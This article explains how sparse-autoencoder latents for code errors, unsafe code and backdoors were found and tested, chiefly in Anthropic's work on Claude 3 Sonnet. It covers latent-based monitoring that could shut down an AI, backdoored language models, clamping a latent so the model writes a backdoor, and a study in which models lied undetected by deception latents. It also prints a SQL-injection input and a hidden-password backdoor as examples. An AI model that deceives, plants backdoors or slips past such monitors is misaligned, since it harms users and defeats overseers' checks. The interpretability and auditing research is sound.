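# Code bug, vulnerability and backdoor features in sparse dictionaries of language models

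## Bugs, vulnerabilities, backdoors and sparse dictionaries

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. A sparse dictionary is a small second network that rewrites those activations as a sum of a few components, called latents or features, drawn from a large learned set. Many latents match something a person can name, such as a city or sarcasm, and some match faults in computer code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported the first code latents from a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Other groups have since looked for similar latents in open models, measured how well they detect faults, and used them to change the code that models write.

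These features might be useful for auditing code. If a model's activations carry a signal that a piece of code is faulty, a reviewer could read that signal directly, even when the model's written answer doesn't mention the fault. Whether the signal is good enough for this depends on what counts as a fault, what a latent responds to, and how detection is scored.

### One login function, three faults

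The Python function below, made up for illustration, checks a name and password against a database. The helper `digest` scrambles the password into the form that the database stores.

```python
def login(db, name, password):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pw_hash = ?"
    row = db.execute(query, (name, digest(password))).fetchone()
    return row is not None
```

Now misspell one variable in the third line:

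```python
    row = db.execute(query, (nmae, digest(password))).fetchone()
```

The variable `nmae` is undefined, so every call stops with an error. Nobody can log in, and an attacker gains nothing. This is a plain bug, a fault that makes a program fail or do something its programmer did not intend.

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the programmer builds the query by gluing strings together:

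```python
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
             "' AND pw_hash = '" + digest(password) + "'")
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

This version works with ordinary names, so it would pass a test suite that used only those. But an attacker can type `alice' OR 'a'='a` as the name. The quote mark after "alice" ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It now accepts any row where the name is alice, or where 'a' equals 'a' and the password matches. Alice's row meets the first condition whatever the password, so the attacker can log in without it. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The *CWE-89* entry lists login without the password among the consequences, and recommends the question-mark placeholders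 used in the original function, which keep user input separate from the command.

For a backdoor, someone adds two lines at the top of the correct version:

```python
    if password == "k7-maintenance":
        return True
```

The *backdoor* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the term as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. MITRE's *CWE-510* calls the same thing a trapdoor and describes it as hidden code that responds to a special input and skips the normal security check. A backdoor differs from other vulnerabilities because its author intended it, but that intent is not always visible in the code. A careless developer could have left the same lines behind after testing. MITRE suspects that ordinary weakness types often describe malicious code well enough, but adds that nobody has investigated this closely.

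The categories overlap. NIST's *BF Software Security Concepts* describes a vulnerability as a causal chain that starts with a bug and ends in an exploitable error. Every vulnerability therefore contains a bug, but the misspelt variable shows that a bug need not lead to a vulnerability. Most of the many definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry require that a threat could exploit or trigger the weakness, but one is broad enough to include any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, such as `nmae`. Two datasets of "vulnerable" code may therefore contain rather different kinds of flaws.

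"Backdoor" has a second meaning in machine learning. A backdoored model is one that someone has trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in its input. NIST's *backdoor pattern* entry gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's chosen label. A backdoored language model might write code with a backdoor in it, but its bad behavior might also have nothing to do with code.

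### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one activation vector, x, per token. The individual entries of x are hard to interpret because models appear to pack more concepts into the vector than it has entries, so a single neuron responds to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) cites a neuron that fires for Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual form of sparse dictionary, is meant to separate these concepts.

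It has two halves. The encoder computes one number per latent, the latent's activation: it multiplies x by a learned set of weights w, adds an offset b, and applies a function that removes low values. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one learned direction d per latent, each scaled by that latent's activation. In the Claude 3 Sonnet version, with M latents:

```
encoder:  f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)
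decoder:  x̂  = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M
loss:     |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + … + f_M |d_M|)
```

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. M is much larger than the number of entries in x. Training lowers the average loss over many tokens, and the loss has two competing terms. The squared error falls as the copy of x becomes more accurate. The L1 penalty grows with the total activation, so it pushes most latents to zero. The penalty weights each activation by the length of its direction, |d|. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without turning any latents off.

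A high λ loses information, while a low one leaves so many latents active that the result is hard to interpret (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore not captured, and it could include a signal about faulty code that no latent represents.

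ReLU has a weakness that matters for detection. Suppose that, before ReLU, a latent has the value 5 on faulty lines and 0.4 on sound ones. ReLU lets the 0.4 through, so the latent counts as active on sound code. Lowering the offset by 1 removes that false alarm, but the faulty lines now give 4 instead of 5, and the copy of x gets worse. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold θ for each latent:

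```
JumpReLU(z) = z  if z > θ,  otherwise 0
```

With θ = 1, the same latent gives 5 and 0. They also replaced the L1 penalty with L0, a count of active latents, so that strong and weak activations are penalized equally. Because a count changes in jumps, it provides no usable slope for adjusting θ in training, so they used an approximate slope in a narrow window around the threshold. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed x at least as well as two other designs, Gated and TopK, at the same sparsity. Tahimic and Cheng used JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

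Sparse dictionary training does not use information about whether code is faulty. The activation threshold is set for reconstruction and sparsity, so an active feature does not show that a program is faulty. Anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector still has to choose a cut-off and test it.

### Labels, clamping and steering

Training produces latents that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they share. If the passages all contain programs that crash, they would label the latent something like "code error". Shu and colleagues call this method MaxAct. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 passages for each latent they discussed.

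A second model can check how well a latent's label fits the passages that activate it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activating passages for each of four latents with simple meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strongly activating passages matched the labels well, but weakly activating ones did so less reliably.

Because this procedure starts from passages where the latent fires, it reveals little about how often the latent fails to fire on text that fits the label. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring these failures, and for a code auditor each one is a missed fault. The top passages may also share more than one property. Twenty crashing programs could equally be twenty short exercises by beginners, with the latent responding to the beginners' style.

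A label also doesn't show that the latent affects what the model does. To test that, researchers intervene while the model runs. One method is clamping, in which they fix the latent's activation at a chosen value v, often a multiple of its highest observed value, and let the later layers compute from the altered activations. In effect, this adds (v − f) times the latent's direction to x. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

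Steering by addition is simpler:

```
x_steered = x + α d
```

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Unlike clamping, this method adds the same amount whether or not the latent was already active. Either method can give misleading results when the change is large. Tahimic and Cheng found that at a high enough α, even a control latent that did not separate correct from incorrect code had a substantial effect on the output. A steering result is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with a control direction at the same strength.

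### What a "bug latent" might be doing

If a latent is labeled "code error" and clamping it changes the model's output, it could still have any of at least three different roles.

A latent might detect a fault that is already in the text. It would then be active on a login function that builds its query by joining strings and inactive on one that uses placeholders. The natural test is a buggy/fixed pair, which is the same program before and after a repair.

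A latent might instead predict that the model is about to write faulty code, at a point where a login function, for example, has been requested but not yet written. Tahimic and Cheng took their readings at this point, on the last token of the prompt. A latent that is predictive there reflects something about the task or the model's understanding of it, which is not evidence that it would detect an injection flaw in someone else's finished program.

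Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond both to insecure code and to abstract discussion of security flaws. This breadth is impressive to researchers but a nuisance in an audit, since a comment such as "this line used to allow SQL injection" could activate such a latent even if the query below it has already been fixed.

One latent may have more than one of these roles, but evidence for one role is not evidence for another, so the later sections treat them separately.

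### Scoring a detector

To use a latent as a detector, one picks a cut-off and flags every program that exceeds it. Each program then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, faulty and flagged), false positives (FP, sound but flagged), false negatives (FN, faulty but missed) and true negatives (TN, sound and left alone). Precision is the share of flagged programs that are faulty, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of faulty programs that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

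```
F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
```

True negatives do not appear in it, and this makes F1 easy to inflate. Take n programs of which a share p, the base rate, are faulty, and flag all of them. Then TP = pn, FP = (1 − p)n and FN = 0, so

```
F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p)
```

If a fraction p of programs are faulty, flagging every program gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.667 at p = 0.5 and 0.824 at p = 0.7. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a detector with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything, whatever the base rate. Tuning a weak latent's threshold for F1 therefore tends to move it towards flagging everything, so any F1 figure needs 2p/(1 + p) next to it.

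The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four groups:

```
MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))
```

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to +1, and a coin toss scores 0 on average. If the detector flags everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020) show in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* why 0 is the sensible value there too. In one of their examples, with 50 positive and 50 negative cases, a classifier catches 47 of the positives but wrongly flags 45 of the negatives. Its MCC is 0.07, while its F1 is 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 it would get by flagging all 100 cases.

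The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots recall against the share of sound programs flagged, at every possible cut-off. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis systems, describes the area as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC compares one faulty program with one sound program at a time, it does not depend on how rare faults are. For the same reason it does not measure precision, an objection that Chicco and Jurman (2023) raise in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*.

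For example, suppose a latent flags 80% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones at some cut-off, and a reviewer applies it to two collections of 1,000 functions.

| | 500 faulty | 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The latent distinguishes faulty from sound code equally well in both collections, so its AUROC would be the same. But in the second collection, the reviewer reads 107 flagged functions to find 8 real faults.

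## The code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known bug latent is number 1,013,764 in the smallest, which has about a million latents. They write it as 1M/1013764 and call it the "code error" feature. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and has long since replaced it with newer models. The study came out in May 2024 but wasn't posted to arXiv until May 2026, so copies dated 2026 report results from 2024.

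Templeton and colleagues studied code because it allows precise statements about what is correct. They checked which inputs activate the latent, then forced its activation higher or lower and observed what the model wrote.

### What activates it

They began with a Python session in a terminal:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The function takes a parameter named `right`, but its body uses `rihgt`, which is undefined. Python raises an error only when the last line calls the function. This is the same kind of mistake as `nmae` in the login function. The latent activates when the model reaches `rihgt` and stays active almost continuously after that, so a reviewer trying to find the faulty line would need to look at where the activation begins.

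The latent also fires on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, so it is not specific to Python. The C prompt prints a source file in a terminal and then compiles it, while the Scheme prompt defines the function and calls it, as the Python prompt does. The syntax differs a good deal across the three languages, and so does the point of failure, because a C compiler rejects the file before anything runs.

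However, the misspelling is identical in all three languages, so a latent that reacted to the string `rihgt` would pass all three tests. Templeton and colleagues therefore put the same typo into an English request to simplify some walking directions, and the latent did not fire. This rules out a detector of the string alone and a general typo detector, but the latent could still be a detector of typos in code.

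To test that, they used two prompts with no misspelling. One was `1 / 0`, which raises an error in Python. The other was this:

```
>>> def repeat(message, n):
...     for _ in range(n):
...         print(message)
...
>>> repeat("hello", -1)
```

The latent fired on both. Templeton and colleagues describe the `repeat` call as invalid input, but Python raises no error, because `range(-1)` is an empty sequence. The loop runs zero times and the function prints nothing. A programmer would still call it a mistake, because repeating a message -1 times makes no sense.

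This suggests that the latent does not track whether the program will fail. It may track something looser, such as code that looks wrong. Or the model may wrongly predict that Python will raise an error, in which case the latent reflects that prediction. Templeton and colleagues don't show how the model continues this prompt, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the latent would alert an auditor to code that runs without error.

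The latent also activates on passages from large text collections that contain array overflows, assertions of something provably false such as `1==2`, a string passed to a function in place of an integer, division by zero, a string added to an integer, a write through a null pointer, and a program exiting with a nonzero code. Most of these are ordinary bugs, but programs often exit with a nonzero code on purpose to report that something failed.

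The eight strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues print include a Lua function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, a C++ template that calls `t.hahahaICrash()`, a Lisp macro that divides by zero in a file whose name begins with `macro-error`, an attempt to import `notAValidPythonModule`, and Python code that requests a page from `wrong.host.badssl.com`. The people who wrote these five seem to have meant them to fail, and they chose names that indicate this. Bugs in working software don't have such names, and the latent may respond to the names as much as to the logic. The `rihgt` prompts are better evidence on this point because no name in them labels the fault. The printed examples add Lua, C++ and another Lisp to the range of languages, but without a working version of each program for comparison.

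The same study includes a tighter test of a different latent, 1M/697189, which responds to functions that add. It fires on the name `bar` when the code defines `bar` as addition, but not when `bar` multiplies. If `bar` only calls another function, the latent fires when that function adds but not when it multiplies. The name and the call are the same each time, so only what the function does can explain the difference.

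The published code error tests have no pair like this. Apart from the English sentence, every example has something wrong with it. Two made-up variations show what is missing:

```python
def add(left, rihgt):        # misspelt throughout, works
    return left + rihgt

def add(left, right):        # spelt correctly, wrong answer
    return left - right
```

A latent for faults should activate on the bottom function but not the top one, while a latent for misspelt names in code would do the reverse.

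### What clamping it does

For the causal tests, Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at every token position. They left alone the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the only change came from the clamped latent.

Clamping the latent usually produced interesting results only at values beyond its natural range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests this may be because a concept normally activates several related latents together, and clamping changes only one of them. The experiments typically used values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum activation. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense, for example by repeating one token forever.

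They gave the model the `add` session with `right` spelt correctly, and clamped the latent to three times its maximum. The right answer to `add(1, 2)` is 3. The model instead wrote a Python traceback, the report that Python prints when a program stops with an error, ending in:

```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'
```

The message is absurd, since adding two integers is one of the most basic things Python does. The traceback also refers to a file called `add.py` in somebody's documents folder, though the prompt shows a live session with no such file. The folder path contained a real person's name, which Templeton and colleagues removed. The model had no fault to describe, so it produced a generic error report with invented details.

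When the code contains the misspelt name `rihgt`, the model correctly predicts a traceback ending in a NameError. Clamping the latent to −5 times its maximum activation makes the model output 3 instead, which is what the function would have returned without the typo.

In the last experiment, Templeton and colleagues kept the misspelt function and the negative clamp, but added an extra `>>>` to the end of the prompt. In a Python session, this marker means that the interpreter is ready for a new line of code. The model then rewrote the whole function with `right` spelt correctly. This surprised the researchers, who acknowledge that the result depends on the details of the prompt, but argue that the fact it happened at all points to a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

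That is a lot to draw from one example. The unsteered output shown for comparison is the traceback again, which appears to continue the prompt without the extra `>>>`. If so, it doesn't show what the unsteered model would have done after that marker. People often retype a function correctly after seeing it fail, and a model trained on many such sessions might do the same without the clamp.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tests whether steering requires the dictionary. For seven concepts, including code errors, it compares the latent with a steering vector built from a few examples of the concept and matching examples without it. The vector is the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second. This is a crude dense direction, and its strength was tuned by hand. For code errors and four other concepts, only the latent steered the model usefully. For the other two, both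 worked about equally well.

The comparison is some evidence that not just any direction produces tracebacks. But Templeton and colleagues judged the outputs by eye, and say that with more examples the dense directions may do as well or better. A random direction of the same size would have been another useful control.

### Does it mean "an error message comes next"?

The `rihgt` prompts in Python, C and Scheme all end where a computer would print an error, either after a function call or after the command to compile. The latent might therefore represent an imminent error message rather than a mistake in the code. Source files under review don't normally contain error messages, so such a latent could be useless for auditing even though it passed every test with a terminal session.

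The table sets the published results against both readings.

| Test | Result | "This code has a mistake" | "An error message comes next" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rihgt` in a terminal session | Fires from the typo onwards | Fits | Fits at the end of the prompt, but the typo comes earlier |
| `rihgt` in English | Silent | Fits | Fits |
| `1 / 0` | Fires | Fits | Fits |
| `repeat("hello", -1)` | Fires | Fits, if a senseless call counts | Fits only if the model wrongly expects an error |
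| Correct code, 3× maximum | Invented traceback | Fits | Fits, and explains the absurd message |
| Faulty code, −5× maximum | Answers 3 | Fits | Fits |
| Faulty code, −5×, extra `>>>` | Retypes the function correctly | Fits loosely | Not predicted |

The two main clamping results don't distinguish between the readings, although they look the most impressive. If the latent simply makes a traceback more likely, raising it would produce a traceback, with whatever content the model can find for it. Lowering it would remove the traceback, leaving 3 as the most likely text after `add(1, 2)`, even if the model still represents the typo.

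The firing tests are more useful here, because they count against the narrow version of the rival reading, in which the latent fires only when an error message is due on the next line. The latent fires at `rihgt`, inside the function definition, where Python prints nothing. Some of the dataset passages also lead to no error message. For example, the code that requests a page from `wrong.host.badssl.com` catches the resulting error and appears to ignore it.

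The latent could still represent something broader, like "this is going to fail", whether or not the failure is about to appear on screen. That would cover the typo, the division by zero, and the program that deliberately exits with a failure code, which a latent for mistakes should not respond to. It would also cover the negative repeat count, if the model misjudged how Python handles it.

This reading is a problem for auditing because some bugs cause no visible failure. Nearly every error on the published list stops the program or makes it report a failure. An `add` function that subtracts does neither, nor does the login function that builds its query by joining strings. Templeton and colleagues found a separate latent for unsafe code, but they report no test of the code error latent on a program that runs normally and returns the wrong answer.

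### What the tests don't measure

Templeton and colleagues print one output per clamp and don't report how many attempts they made or how many worked. It is therefore unclear whether clamping the latent produces the invented traceback reliably, say in nine runs out of ten, or only occasionally.

The clamping experiments also don't show how much the latent contributes without intervention. Strong activation is a poor guide to that contribution. On two prompts unrelated to code, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.12 between latents' activations and the effects of removing them. They estimated the addition latent's natural contribution when the model had to work out the result of a block of code, and it ranked among the ten largest contributors. They give no such estimate for the code error latent.

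Precision is missing as well, since the ratings by Claude 3 Opus covered four other latents.

Recall is harder to measure, which Templeton and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of generating text about a concept without bias. A latent may also be narrower than its label, in which case it would miss many examples that fit the label. For code, pairs of buggy and fixed programs would avoid part of the problem, because whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the latent.

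Templeton and colleagues don't claim that this latent covers all errors, and they suspect that many latents represent different kinds of error. Their finding that larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones makes this plausible. For example, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Scaling Monosemanticity also examined how common a concept must be to get its own latent, using the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached roughly one over the number of working latents. For the smallest dictionary, that is about once in a million tokens. If kinds of bug follow the same pattern, a dictionary of this size would have room for a general error latent but not for one specific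 to a flaw that appears once in a billion tokens. A combination of other latents could still carry information about that flaw, but watching the error latent would not reveal it.

### Naming a latent after its strongest activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, praises the code bug latent but objects to naming latents after the passages that activate them most strongly. The post argues that this gives a false sense of security, because most activations are much weaker and may have little to do with the name.

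The post's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The post argues that, by the study's own ratings, the typical passage where this latent is active is irrelevant to the bridge. Only very strong activations match the bridge, and these make up less than 10% of the total, judging by eye from a graph. The post compares the latent's name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

The accuracy of the latent's name matters a great deal for monitoring, but less for clamping the latent to a high value. According to the post, a system that shut an AI down if its code error latent fired too often would raise too many false alarms, because the latent also fires on things that aren't errors. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false alarms, but the system would then miss some real errors. The post gives no figures for the code error latent, so this part of the argument relies on the Golden Gate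 example.

One reply agreed that researchers shouldn't interpret a latent by its maximum activation alone, but argued that strong activations deserve more weight because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. It suggested weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a latent is weakly active (0.5) on 900 tokens and strongly active (8) on 100. The strong activations occur on only 10% of the active tokens but make up 64% of the total activation (800 of 1,250), so by that measure the latent's name is a reasonable summary. This is a fair answer for steering, but it helps a detector less, because a false alarm takes a reviewer the same time to check however weak the activation behind it.

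The same reply raised the opposite problem, that weak activations of other latents might also carry information about code errors, which monitoring one latent would miss. It counted the −5× experiment as evidence against this, because removing the one latent was enough to make the model ignore the bug. But Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum, which changes the activations much more than removing it would. If the latent's maximum is m and it is at 0.5m on the faulty line, turning it off subtracts 0.5m times its direction from the activations, while clamping it to −5m subtracts 5.5m times its direction, eleven times as much. A change that large could outweigh whatever the other latents contribute, so clamping to zero would have been a cleaner test.

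In response, the post's author suggested ignoring any activation below about half of a latent's maximum. Templeton and colleagues had observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without much loss in reconstruction. But this only moves the cut-off for a code error alarm, and choosing the cut-off still requires labeled code.

The post also questions whether dictionaries find the same latents reliably. Its author could match only 7 of the 22 safety-related latents listed from the study's smallest dictionary to latents listed from its largest. A commenter replied that the lists were never meant to be complete and gave 80% odds that a search of the full dictionary would turn up more matches. The author accepted that this was plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the search.

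### Open models and other languages

Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are private, so outside researchers can repeat the tests only on open models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) applied the study's general method to Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries for all 32 layers. It did not test a code error latent, but its results bear on how far to trust one.

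The basic method worked. A latent labeled for coffee responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other labels were misleading. One latent in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", responds to the letters "coff". It fires on "coffin", and when Ronge and colleagues turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket". An "error" latent for code could similarly respond to the letters "err" wherever they appear. The Claude latent isn't responding only to those letters, since it fires on `rihgt` and `1 / 0`, which don't contain them.

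It was also hard to tell similar latents apart by their labels. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee latents from one layer and chose ten words to suit each label, but the latent with the best-fitting label often did not respond the most. If a dictionary contains many error latents, an auditor may have the same trouble choosing among them. A latent in layer 1 with a label about programming symbols was active on nearly 94% of tokens. These are selected examples from a smaller model with only about 32,000 latents per layer, so they show that labels can fail but not how often.

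Neuronpedia, a website that hosts open dictionaries with machine-written labels, lists some candidates for a code error latent in Gemma Scope. One, from a million-latent dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, is labeled "instances of error codes in a technical context". Neuronpedia describes another, from layer 25, as responding to code snippets with words such as "unable", "error" and "parsing", but a different labeling method labeled it "to". According to Neuronpedia, a third, from layer 20, makes the model more likely to write "error", "bug" and "flaw", but also "Ruskin". All three relate to the vocabulary of errors. A misspelt variable contains none of that vocabulary, so these latents would have to be tested on the `rihgt` prompts, or similar ones, before anyone could call them replications.

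*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its demonstrations cover problems such as toxic text, answers that slip into the wrong human language, and endless repetition. They don't include a code error latent, but anyone could use the dictionaries to look for one.

Two other studies have gone further on code. Tahimic and Cheng searched Gemma 2 for latents that predict whether the model's own code will fail, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) adds Java to the languages tested. Templeton and colleagues started with a latent that already looked like a general error detector and examined what else activated it, which neither of these studies does.

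## The unsafe code and backdoor latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Besides the code error latent, Templeton and colleagues describe two latents that sound better suited to security. Latent 1M/570621, which they call the "unsafe code" feature, comes from their smallest dictionary and fires on security vulnerabilities. Latent 34M/1385669, from their largest dictionary, fires on discussions of backdoors.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* usually found latents by running a few prompts about a topic through the model and looking at which latents fired. For the unsafe code latent, it instead used a small labeled set of secure and vulnerable code examples, adapted from an earlier study of backdoored models. It trained a linear classifier on latent activations to separate the two groups, then looked for latents that helped the classifier do so. This is a better start than a topic search because it penalizes latents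 that also fire on secure code.

With a small set, though, a latent can separate the examples by luck. Suppose there were 20 examples, and each latent had a 50% chance of firing on each one. A given latent would fire on exactly the vulnerable examples with probability 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. The smallest dictionary has 1,048,576 latents, so on average one of them would separate the examples perfectly by chance. Real latents are inactive most of the time, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why the latent needs to be tested on code that wasn't used to choose it. Templeton and colleagues don't report such a test, the size of the set, or the classifier's accuracy.

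"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not show that the unsafe code latent works across programming languages. Some of the paper's latents for basic Python syntax also fired on Java but not on more distant languages such as Haskell. The code error latent was the only concrete example the researchers had found of a latent that spans many languages.

### Responses to images

Both latents also fire on images, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text. The unsafe code latent fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor latent fires on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewelry concealing a USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

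The backdoor latent responds to pictures of hidden cameras, which contain no code, so it can't be a detector of programming syntax. It also seems broader than its name, because NIST defines a backdoor as giving access to a computer system, which a hidden camera doesn't do. Each picture shows an object that does something its victim doesn't know about. The same study lists separate latents for spying on someone without their knowledge and for things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath, and either label would fit the camera or the jewelry about as well as "backdoor" does.

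It is unclear how broad the concept is, because the researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and don't show how the backdoor latent responds to an ordinary necklace or a security camera in plain sight. If it also fired on those, it would not be specific to hidden devices.

Templeton and colleagues see this kind of generality as a reason for optimism. If other latents, like the unsafe code one, respond both to discussions of a danger and to the danger itself, a dictionary trained on text that only discusses a danger might still detect real instances of it. This would matter a lot for backdoors, since people presumably write about them far more often than they publish disguised ones. But the researchers call the observation very preliminary, and their example is the unsafe code latent, not the backdoor latent.

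### Thirteen bytes for a fourteen-byte string

To test whether the unsafe code latent affects what the model writes, the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum while the model wrote a short C program. The program copies the text "Hello, World!" into a new block of memory and prints it.

The text has 13 characters, counting the comma, the space and the exclamation mark. C marks the end of a string with an extra zero byte, so storing it takes 14 bytes. The function `strlen` counts only the 13 characters, while `strcpy` copies the zero byte too. The difference comes down to one line:

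```c
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);  /* default: 14 bytes */
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1));      /* clamped: 13 bytes */
strcpy(dest, str1);                     /* writes 14 bytes either way */
```

The clamped model writes code that puts the last byte outside the block. This is a buffer overflow, a common source of serious vulnerabilities in C. The code also never calls `free` to release the memory, and it leaves out the line break at the end of the printed text.

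Someone running the program would probably notice nothing, because memory allocators commonly round small requests up and the stray byte would usually fall into unused space. An attacker couldn't exploit it because the string is fixed in the program, and the missing `free` does no harm because the program ends straight afterwards. The clamped model therefore wrote two bugs of a kind that can become security problems in larger programs that handle outside input. This result is still more relevant to an auditor than the invented traceback, because the faulty program compiles and looks fine.

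The clamp's effect inside the model is less clear. The clamped program differs only in omitting the `+ 1`, the call to `free` and the line break. A latent that made the model write shorter or sloppier code would have had the same effect, and the missing line break has nothing to do with security. The login function would be a better test because the version that joins strings is longer than the safe one, so a latent for brevity would not produce it, though one for sloppiness might. For the unsafe code latent, the study shows only this one C program and gives no comparison with a random direction at the same strength. It also doesn't report whether turning the latent down makes the model's code safer.

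### A backdoor that names itself

Clamping the backdoor latent made the model write a working backdoor, with helpful comments and a variable name containing "backdoor".

Someone hiding a backdoor would not label it in the code. Code labelled this way is typical of tutorials and security write-ups, and a model has seen many of those in training. If the latent represents "this text is about backdoors", raising it would push the model towards writing a tutorial, and the output would look much like the published one. Alternatively, the latent may represent hidden access, and the model may label the code because it usually writes readable, commented code.

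Four made-up versions of the earlier login function would tell these two readings apart:

| Login function | If the latent represents talk of backdoors | If it represents hidden access |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the secret password, no comment | Silent | Fires |
| Accepts the secret password, with a comment calling it a backdoor | Fires | Fires |
| Correct, with the comment "old backdoor removed" | Fires | Silent |
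| Correct, no comment | Silent | Silent |

The steered output resembles the function in the second row, for which both readings predict the same thing. An auditor cares most about the top row, but the study doesn't show the latent recognizing a backdoor whose author tried to disguise it. The study's label, "Discussion of backdoors in code", favors the reading that the latent represents talk about backdoors. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies from lying, and they say their work doesn't show that any latent is useful for safety in practice, only that this is plausible.

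Research on lying suggests that latents that respond to text about a behavior may have little to do with whether the model engages in it. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put 38 models in a game where a player with a hidden identity has to lie about it to win, and every model lied at least once. In Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, about secrecy, fired reliably. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model went on lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

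DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played only two games. Lies in a game may also differ from other lies because the rules invite them. But a latent that fires when people write about deception does not necessarily fire when a model deceives someone, and a latent that fires on writing about backdoors could likewise fail to fire on a real backdoor.

### Rare faults may have no latent

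A dictionary might well contain a latent for talk of backdoors and none for disguised backdoors, simply because disguised backdoors are rarer or harder to spot in the training text. By the rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a concept needs a frequency of roughly one over the number of live latents. Latents that never fire on a sample of ten million tokens count as dead, and the largest dictionary had many of them:

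| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency at which a concept probably gets a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

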